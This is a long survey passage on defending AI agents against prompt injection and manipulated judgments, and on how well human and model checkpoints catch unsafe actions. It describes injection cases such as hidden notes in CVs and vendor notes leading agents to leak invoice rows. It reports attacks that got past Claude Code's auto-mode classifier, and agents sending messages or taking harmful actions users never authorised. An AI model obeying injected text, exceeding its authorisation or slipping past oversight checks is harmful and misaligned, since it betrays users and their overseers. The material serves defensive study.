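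The equation requires stability but not accuracy, so a reviewer that gives every paper a 5 satisfies it, as does a refund desk that approves every claim.

### Why restricting actions leaves the verdict open

Qu and colleagues rated eleven defences against the four properties. "Full" means the design provably enforces the property, and "partial" means the design has a relevant mechanism that an attacker could bypass. The last three rows cover defences for OpenClaw, whose users install add-ons written by strangers.

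| Defence | Instructions | Data flow | Judgment | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield, DRIFT | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Partial | Guaranteed as far as its rules go | None | None |
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Partial | None | None | Partial |
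| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The ratings are based on analysis of the designs rather than on test attacks. No design fully protects the model's judgment. The five rated as partially protecting it rely mainly on detecting or removing hostile text, and these methods can easily miss text that merely boasts.

Progent and CaMeL control tool calls, which have a definite form, so software can compare a recipient with a list or label an amount with its source. A judgment has no such form, and the designer can't keep the untrusted text away from the model because the model needs it as evidence. A biased review therefore breaks no rule, because the user asked for a score and the agent submits one through a permitted tool. A wrongly approved refund breaks no rule either.

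In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) limited what the acting model receives. In their shopping agent, a separate model reads each customer review and passes on only two whole numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. A number can't carry an instruction, and injection attacks stopped working in their tests. But a fake rave review can still get a 10 for support, and the researchers put misleading input outside the scope of their defence.

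Guarantees about data flow have limits too. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) proves that labels can stop an agent from copying secrets to a public place, but an observer might still infer something about those secrets from which actions the agent takes. Preventing that would mean forbidding nearly every public action once the agent had read a secret.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

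Qu and colleagues call a change irrelevant if it doesn't alter the "ground-truth answer" of a correct reasoner. On one of two possible readings, the ground truth is the actual state of the kettle, which no sentence can change. A customer's false claim that the kettle arrived cracked would then be irrelevant, but so would a true one, and the desk would have to ignore honest complaints too.

If the ground truth is what a careful reader would conclude from the complaint, the false sentence is relevant because it would persuade that reader too. The equation therefore doesn't cover ordinary lying. This second reading is the workable one, but it makes judgment integrity narrower than its name suggests.

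In practice, whoever writes the tests still has to decide what should sway a careful reader, and that depends on the task. An expert's praise shouldn't affect an assessment of a paper's methods, but an employer may reasonably give it weight in a job reference.

Once testers have decided that the praise shouldn't matter, they can catch violations without knowing the right answer. If adding the praise raises a paper's score from 5 to 7, that is a failure, whatever score the paper deserved.

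Confirming that the equation always holds is much harder. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) studies a similar condition, under which a model's security decisions may depend on a text's meaning but not on its wording or encoding. The paper leaves the definition of "same meaning" to the application. A text has endless variants, and developers can train and test a model on only some of them, so success on those can't guarantee success on the rest.

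That much is sound, but Pant and colleagues also conclude that perfect prevention inside such a model is impossible. This doesn't follow, because a useless model that refused every request would meet their condition. Their proof supports the weaker claim that finite training and testing can't certify a useful model. Their result doesn't cover rules enforced outside the model. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a related limit for filters wrapped around a model, under its own assumptions.

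A running system can't check the equation either, because it receives the paper with the praise already inserted and has no clean copy to compare it with. Making a clean copy would require software that could already identify the irrelevant sentences.

#### Comparing the agent with a reference

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, November 2026) defines integrity without needing a right answer. It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and reads the same kinds of material but never obeys instructions in it. The agent has *relative integrity* if an attacker can't make it do anything that the reference agent couldn't also do, given the same trusted inputs and some outside text. A proof-checking program verified the theorems.

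In Dongol's example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The agent violates relative integrity if it obeys an instruction in the invoice to make a second payment, because the reference agent pays only once. Obeying an instruction to change the payee to Mallory is not a violation, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice named Mallory as the payee. An agent can therefore be proven to satisfy relative integrity and still pay the wrong person. The refund desk would satisfy it no matter how easily a complaint fooled its model, because an honest complaint could have triggered the same payment.

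Dongol also analyses a support desk where a model decides whether a customer's email contains the right credential. If the model accepts an unsupported claim that the sender has been verified, one email can unlock any customer's order details. This worry is realistic, because in recordings of an online game where models guarded players' accounts, Dongol found one short input that had got past 43 of the players' defences.

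The desk can be repaired by having the model only extract the credential from the email, while ordinary code compares it with the customer's record. Dongol proves that the desk then meets a stricter condition, which covers leaks and actions together, whatever model it uses. This works because the record contains the correct credential. The same repair isn't available to the refund shop, which has no record of whether the kettle was cracked.

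### The worst of k outcomes

A designer can also limit the damage without assuming anything about the model's judgment. Suppose the software accepts only k outcomes, and the losses they could cause are L₁ to Lₖ. Whatever the attacker writes and whatever the model concludes, one of those outcomes will happen, so:

loss ≤ max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ)

Manipulation can therefore cause nothing worse than the worst of the k outcomes. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

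For claims of $200 or less, the refund desk can pay or refuse. Refusing a bogus claim costs nothing, so the shop can lose at most $200 per bogus request. If all 1,000 requests in a day were bogus and the model approved every one, the shop would lose at most $200,000, or $5,000 with the daily cap. Adding "send to a clerk" as a third option might prevent some mistakes, but the worst case would still be a loss of $200 per request.

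The limit holds only if the software fixes every detail that affects the loss, including the amount, and the model judges each request separately. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the second point about a tool that recommends products from customer reviews. If a separate model call handles each review, a hostile review can make itself look favourable but can't affect how the tool reads the others. If a shop put 50 refund complaints into one prompt to save money, a single complaint could influence all 50 verdicts and put up to $10,000 at risk.

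#### Counting bits

Some researchers measure the restriction in bits of information instead of money. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that triages bug reports without reading them. A program gives each report to a temporary model with no tools and no access to the project, and asks, for example, whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. The program converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", treating anything unexpected as "unclear", and passes only that word to the agent.

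A hostile report can therefore pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the agent each time, which is far too little for an instruction, as long as nothing else, such as the timing of the reply, reveals information.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* suggests that a system's rules could let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text decide a consequential action, because the text then has only one bit of influence. But one bit can be enough to cause harm, since a fraudster seeking a refund needs only a yes. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that their menu limits how far a page can steer the answer but doesn't ensure that the answer is right.

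The bits also add up over repeated questions. An attacker who controls 20 yes-or-no answers can choose among 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences. If those answers determine an agent's next steps, the attacker may regain much of the influence that the menu was meant to remove.

### Whether agents will always be open to injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The argument has three premises:

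1. An agent sometimes has to act on claims in outside text. If it ignored them all, it would ignore genuine approvals too.
2. It can't verify every such claim before it has to decide.
3. An attacker can make a false claim that looks exactly like a true one and contradicts nothing the agent has verified.

A genuine request, which an agent should act on, can look identical to an attack, which it shouldn't. Let p be the probability that the agent acts on what it sees. It then wrongly acts on the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

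Suppose an honest customer and a fraudster send the refund desk identical letters, with nothing else to tell them apart. If the desk pays 90% of such letters, it pays 90% of the fraudulent ones and refuses 10% of the honest ones. Neither a more capable model nor a human clerk would do better with the same information.

The mathematics is correct, but the paper's title overstates the result. The 50% figure applies only to pairs of situations that look identical, so it isn't an agent's overall error rate. The paper also uses "prompt injection" broadly enough to include lies about who approved what. The theorem doesn't imply that agents must always obey commands planted in a document. CaMeL still prevents outside text from adding a step to the plan because it separates planning from reading.

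The best reply is that the result depends on what the agent can verify, a point Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make themselves in an appendix. If a trusted source can distinguish the two situations, they no longer look identical and the theorem doesn't apply. For example, the agent could check the department head's digital signature, look up the approval in the expense system, or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each check covers only some claims. They also predict, but do not prove, that the problem will grow as agents become more autonomous.

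The prediction is plausible for a general assistant that handles a whole mailbox, but the owner of a narrower system can choose which claims the system acts on. The refund shop could require customers to return the broken kettle before it pays. This would settle whether the kettle was cracked, though not always who cracked it, and honest customers would have to post the kettle back.

Some of the missing information is what the user wants. In 100 test scenarios, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents an email from a colleague that made two requests. The user had authorised the first but not the second, which was to write to somebody outside the organisation. Nobody was trying to deceive the agent. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero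 for the other two. An authorisation check that held every outside message until the user approved it would have stopped the remaining 12%.

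## Human checkpoints and what reviewers catch

Holding a message until the user approves it helps only if the user refuses the messages that shouldn't go out. In 2026 studies of approval prompts, reviewers refused from about 5% to 76% of the requests they should have refused. Differences in the reviewers' tasks and the information they had explain much of the gap.

### A permitted step that completes a forbidden sequence

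*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing injected instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user lets the agent send files, has approved the auditor as a recipient, and sees nothing odd in the file's name, but sending it would break the user's rule that the auditor receive only summary totals.

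A reviewer who compares each step with a list of permitted actions will find nothing wrong. Copying the rows does no harm while the file stays where it is, and sending the auditor a file would be fine if it held only totals. The two steps break the rule only in combination, and the final request looks the same as it would in an unmanipulated run. Muruaga's argument that a system should judge each request in light of the session so far therefore applies to human reviewers too, but they need to see the session history to do this.

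In a study published in November, Hossain and colleagues compared ways of showing reviewers an agent's request. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them violations, for 960 decisions in all. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of all earlier events. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated their combined effect in one sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It also linked that sentence to the relevant events and left the reviewer to decide whether the action broke the rule.

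| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts in any form. The summary's advantage over the log is much less certain. Reviewers gave 29 unsafe approvals out of 120 with the summary and 39 out of 120 with the log. Adjusted for differences between tasks and people, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Reviewers also decided about five seconds faster with the summary, though the interval for that difference barely excludes zero.

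The summary was meant to make chains of several steps visible, but it didn't help reviewers catch violations that depended on them. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such violations with either interface. The sample is small, but the researchers think a single sentence may be too short for these cases.

Legitimate approvals fell as the interfaces improved, which would matter more outside the laboratory, where violations are rare. Suppose a clerk at the refund shop performed like these volunteers and reviewed 1,000 claims, 10 of them false. With the plain prompt, the clerk would approve five or six false claims and refuse about 82 honest ones. With the summary, the clerk would approve two or three false claims and refuse about 140 honest ones. The shop would turn away about 58 more honest customers to stop about three more false claims. A real clerk who seldom saw a false claim would probably refuse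 fewer claims, both honest and false.

### Approving by habit

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency of people who answer many prompts to start approving them without reading them. Much of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts.

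The 97% approval rate proves little on its own. If 97% of the requests were safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most were probably routine. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they could evidently say no. But a user can reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution.

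An experiment gives better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

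Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make an automated alternative the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%, since the people who reached 50 prompts could have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Still, even if real developers caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers, they would miss most of them.

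Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files and found that the user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the permission prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

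Uninformative prompts are a separate problem from fatigue. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script, and even an alert reviewer can't tell from the prompt what those commands are. People post about agents when something goes wrong, so we can't tell from these reports how often either problem leads to harm.

### A model at the checkpoint

Anthropic's alternative is *auto mode*, in which a model called a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. When Anthropic gave the classifier the same planted commands, it blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had stopped.

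Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. A person placed behind the classifier would have stopped 6 of the 116 commands that it missed. This counts against the common idea of adding a human as a second line of defence, at least if the human is answering routine prompts. However, Anthropic gives no false positive rate for this test, so the comparison is incomplete.

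Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's main individual and team plans in August. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). So for many users, the checkpoint is now a model's verdict, and anyone who could manipulate it could get an action approved.

Anthropic designed the classifier to see the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read, according to an earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This prevents hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier directly and a misled agent from arguing for its actions. That seems wise, given how often one model deceived another in Smith and colleagues' experiment. But it also means the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel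 a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

The earlier account also covers 52 real cases, collected by Anthropic, in which Claude tried to do something harmful that the user hadn't authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

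An outside test also found the worst results in cases where permission is unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions in the test never reached the classifier, because auto mode didn't send it every kind of action. Among the actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the choice of tasks and don't regard the two results as contradictory. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the April figures may no longer apply.

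In one round of changes, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, write synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting.

Anthropic also commissioned a test by Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time even with the permission checks switched off. The models' own resistance therefore accounts for nearly all of the result, and the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation.

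Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports an independent attack, published by Johann Rehberger on 26 August, that worked against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. Two versions of a second attack worked in three and four of five runs. Rehberger acknowledged that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. The attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs had used, so its success doesn't contradict the score of 0 out of 720. As in the invoice example, each step of the attack looked reasonable alone.

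Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its experiment suggests that these reviews will work only if they are rare and separate from routine prompts, because developers who have just approved 50 harmless commands judge the next one poorly.

### People who aren't looking for a problem

A developer who gets a permission prompt has to answer it, but someone who gives an agent a whole task may just read the result and carry on. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment in which 303 people did everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

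Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". The figure was 20.0% for those who saw a reminder beside each of the agent's answers, and 25.0% for those whose work stopped until they acknowledged an alert. The paper gives two sets of group sizes, about 100 people each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the margins of error are unclear. The alerts appeared when the agent's output was suspicious. A real product would need a detector to identify suspicious output, and the detector would make mistakes.

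The alert helped most when people could check its warning quickly. When the agent was searching the web, the share of people who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the general warning to 50% with the alert. In a travel-booking task, where checking meant comparing itineraries, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more because they took the alerts as a sign of a careful system.

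Careful checking can also fail. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of 36 people who completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a defect. One program was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. No attacker was involved, but someone reviewing a manipulated verdict is in the same position, because the output looks right and nothing signals a fault.

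Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required test, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. For example, if a program ignored refunds, rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. In five cases, a participant's own check revealed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked.

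Participants seemed more vigilant just after seeing the agent fail. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this result is tentative. The overall success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier work turned out, though practice may explain some of the increase.

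Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people supervising an agent on websites with *dark patterns*, which are designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Supervising an agent sometimes worked better than doing the task by hand. People avoided harmful preselected options 80% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. They did worse as supervisors on sites that forced visitors to register, avoiding the pattern 25% of the time, compared with 40% alone. The paper's text reports that supervision helped with 14 of the 16 types of dark pattern, but its table shows improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2.

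The gains came largely from caution. Supervisors often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, without identifying the trick. They also tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised only on returning to the site that they might be too small. Participants nearly always checked an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, but they often couldn't tell what the agent had looked at or why it had chosen one option over another.

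### Why the catch rates differ

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, a model let eight routine actions run and passed the other ten to the user, who blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked about 40%.

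| Study | What people were doing | How common the problem was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, with prompts in between | One planted command per session | 14% |
| Li and colleagues | Everyday and professional tasks with an agent | Every task | 9% to 25% noticed something |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Producing working code with an agent | One task in three | 39% |
| Yan | Supervising an agent's day | 7 of 18 actions | 40% to 60% |
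| Hossain and colleagues | Judging requests | Half of the requests | 45% to 76% |

The people who did best were only judging requests, while those who did worst were trying to get something else done. Rare problems are probably harder to catch, but rarity can't be the main explanation, because Li and colleagues attacked every task and few participants noticed. Several said they had been concentrating on the task.

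Fatigue explains only part of why reviewers miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, and 5% later. Volunteers who used Hossain and colleagues' plain prompt had little more information and caught 45%. That 28-point gap between the studies is more than twice the 12-point fall among Anthropic's testers, although the studies used different requests and different people. In Yan's study, cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't improve blocking, even though the model had passed all seven excessive actions to the user. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, but it suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people careful.

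The stakes have surprisingly little effect on what reviewers catch. Among people asked to approve every action, 79% blocked a public post announcing that the user was travelling, and only 12% blocked an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many users might have welcomed the call, so approving it was hardly a serious mistake. But permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions and adding $12 of travel insurance were each approved by 12 of 34 people. In Li and colleagues' study, participants rated a medical report as their most serious task, yet they noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it. Nothing real was at risk in either study, and people might take more care with their own money or health.

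The information on the screen has the clearest effect, because Hossain and colleagues varied it while keeping the requests the same. Reviewers caught 45% of violations when they saw the plain prompt and 67.5% when they saw the full log. No comparable experiment has varied only the reviewer's main job or only the stakes, so the evidence for those factors comes from comparing studies that differ in several ways.

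### Which checkpoints the evidence favours

The results support not asking people to make decisions that a rule can settle. Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind their interface as an authorization check without human review. The software tracks which files came from which data and compares the effect of each action with the user's instructions. It cut the number of attacked runs that ended in a violation from 52 of 120 to 6 with one model, and from 58 to 7 with another. With both models, the agents completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. But when the software had only a partial record of events, blocking everything it was unsure about reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a statement of what is missing.

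In Yan's study, people who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which deferred the decision to a later prompt. When prompted about excessive actions, they approved two thirds. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two of the seven excessive actions without stopping anything the task needed, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Yan can't say why people who had written rules approved so many excessive actions. They reported feeling as much in control as the other groups did, so designers can't rely on users' impressions to tell whether a checkpoint protects them.

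When a person has to decide, one considered decision about results seems better than dozens about commands. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds all of an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together. This should also save time, since the user answers fewer prompts. The system shows the agent what each command did, so the agent can undo its own mistakes. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents undid the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agents like part of the job and stayed on hold for the user. Holding changes works only for things that someone can still undo, so the system asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

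A long list of changes can go unread. Hossain and colleagues' results favour putting the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the changes at the top, with the evidence one click away. The text has to come from a trusted record of what happened, because if the agent wrote the summary, an outsider who had misled the agent could also mislead the reviewer. Even a trusted record can be incomplete, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could make reviewers less careful. They call for a study that measures how many deliberately wrong summaries people catch.

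Li and colleagues' results suggest interrupting reviewers only when they can check the warning in a few seconds, and giving them whatever they need to check it. For the agent that ranked job candidates, that could mean displaying the hidden note beside the CV. An organisation could also plant harmless test cases among real requests and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved after seeing their results, though nobody has shown how long the improvement lasts. The tests would at least let the organisation measure its reviewers' catch rate instead of assuming it.

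The refund shop has also been assuming that its clerk will catch some share of false claims. If a fraudster submits 100 false $200 claims a day, the software pays 25 before reaching the daily cap and leaves 75 to the clerk. A clerk who approved 24% of those, as the reviewers with the consequence summary did, would pay about 18. A clerk who approved 95%, as the testers did late in a session, would pay about 71. Over three days, the shop would lose $25,800 in the first case and $57,600 in the second, compared with $60,000 without the cap. These figures are not forecasts, because the clerk's task differs from the ones in the experiments. But the clerk would have a better chance of catching the fraud with a screen that showed how early the cap ran out each day, since the clerk couldn't learn that from any single claim.

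## Weighing safeguards against the gains from automation

The refund shop uses a model so that nobody has to read 1,000 requests a day. A clerk who spent 35 seconds on each would need almost ten hours a day, and customers would wait longer for their money. Whether this review is worthwhile depends on what automation saves, how often attacks arrive and how many the clerk would catch.

### What unreviewed action saves

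Security monitoring needs automation. Koutidis and colleagues describe more alerts than analysts can read, most of them false or trivial. They cite field studies in which the main cost was analysts' time, not detection. A company with 10,000 alerts a day would need about 12 people on eight-hour shifts even if each alert took only 35 seconds to review. Software can also respond overnight without waking anyone.

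The damage that the faster response prevents is harder to estimate. Koutidis and colleagues tested their system without carrying out any of its proposals, so the test doesn't show how much sooner it would stop an intruder. They still recommend running it with human approval or a delay, because its filter is too slow for immediate control. They also warn that a wrong response in an industrial plant could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller.

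Automated triage saves open-source maintainers time. If a project gets 40 issues a day and each takes three minutes to read and label, triage takes two hours a day, which is a lot for a volunteer. Most of the time saved comes from having the model label issues, so Cline's triage model could have saved nearly as much time without the ability to run commands.

Anthropic reports the most specific figure for programming: auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests than non-users. It doesn't explain how it accounted for differences between the two groups. Developers who run several agents at once probably submit more code anyway and have more reason to switch off permission prompts. Someone may still have to review each pull request.

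Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a customer article published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That is about what one would expect from removing most of the interruptions, so the article's examples are better evidence of the benefit. In one, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning, although nobody would have been awake to approve its commands.

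Anthropic also argues that auto mode reduces harm. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people may choose manual approval for riskier work. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems, where mistakes do the most damage. If many users do this, manual sessions would look worse even if manual review reduced harm.

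### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a clerk at the refund shop reviews every claim the model approves. With the fullest information, reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues typically took 33 to 39 seconds, so 35 seconds is a reasonable guess. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, each review costs:

35 ÷ 3,600 × $30 = $0.29

Let m be the share of these claims that are manipulated and false, and c the share of false claims that the clerk catches. If every false claim is for $200, a review saves m × c × $200 on average. It pays for itself when:

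m > $0.29 ÷ (c × $200)

If a clerk catches 75.8% of false claims, the rate at which Hossain and colleagues' best-informed reviewers caught unsafe requests, the review is worth the clerk's time once about 0.19% of claims (1 in 520) are manipulated. If the clerk catches only 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, the threshold is about 1.1% (1 in 93).

Both catch rates come from tasks other than judging whether a stranger's kettle is cracked. A clerk with only a plausible letter to go on might do worse than either group, and at a catch rate of 5% the threshold would be 2.9%.

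The calculation also assumes that the clerk never refuses an honest customer. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs the shop $10 in correspondence and lost goodwill, and the shop eventually pays the refund anyway. If w is the share of honest claims refused, the condition becomes:

m × c × $200 > $0.29 + (1 − m) × w × $10

The table shows the resulting thresholds. The best-informed reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 14.2% of legitimate requests, and Claude Code users reject 3% of ordinary permission prompts.

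| Share of false claims caught | No honest claims refused | 3% refused | 14.2% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.8% | 0.19% | 0.39% | 1.1% |
| 13.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Reviews by a careful clerk who refuses 14.2% of honest customers are justified at about the same level of fraud as reviews by a careless clerk who refuses none. A shop would miss this if it measured only how much fraud its clerk caught.

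The size of the claim matters just as much. With a 75.8% catch rate and no wrongful refusals, the threshold is 1.9% for $20 claims and 0.04% for $1,000 claims. This supports the shop's practice of sending larger claims to a clerk, although the calculation doesn't show that $200 is the right cutoff.

#### Quiet days and attacks

In the earlier example based on the résumé study, the shop made one wrongful payment every two days, or 0.05% of its requests. Reviewing all 1,000 claims a day would cost $292 and save at most $76, so the shop would do better to accept the losses. But if a fraudster submits 100 false $200 claims a day, making 10% of requests false, even the clerk who catches 13.6% of false claims would save about $2,700 a day for the same $292.

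The shop can't know which kind of day it will have, but it can adjust the amount of review to what happens. Checking 20 random claims costs about $6 a day, and a spending cap slightly above the usual daily total would send claims to the clerk only when payments rise sharply.

The formula suits the refund desk because each mistake costs a known, limited amount, but it is a poor guide when one mistake could ruin a company. If a wrong verdict could cost $1 million, even reviewers who catch only 13.6% of attacks would pay for themselves once about 1 request in 466,000 was manipulated. They would still miss roughly six of every seven attacks, so the company would also need an authorization check to prevent the loss.

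### How often an agent should ask

The refund desk makes one decision per claim, but an agent may take dozens of steps before it finishes. Checking every step wastes the user's time, and checking only at the end can force the user to redo everything. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it has about a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error.

In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) model this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use agents. Users typically looked at the result, searched through the steps for the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work.

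Suppose the user has verified the first i steps and will look again after step j. The expected time to finish is:

T(i, j) = C + P₀ × R(j) + Σ Pₘ × [Dₘ + Fₘ + Aₘ + R(m − 1)]

C is the time the user needs to check the result at step j. P₀ is the probability that all the steps since the last check are correct, and R(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum covers the cases where a step went wrong. Pₘ is the probability that step m contains the first error, Dₘ is the time to find it, Fₘ the time to explain the correction, and Aₘ the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j. R(m − 1) is the shortest expected time from the last correct step to the end.

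The program starts with the required final check and works backwards, choosing the next checkpoint that gives the lowest expected time. It schedules more checks when the agent is unreliable or slow to redo its work, and fewer when each check takes a long time.

Zhou and colleagues tested a schedule of intermediate checks with 48 people on simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Average completion time fell 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds with intermediate checks. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by 2% when the mistake came midway, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

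The model has two weaknesses as a guide to security. It assumes that users who look at a wrong result will recognise it, although the first eight users failed to identify an error in 5 of their 40 trials. It also measures only time, so adding the wrong item to a shopping basket counts the same as sending a confidential file if each takes ten seconds to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

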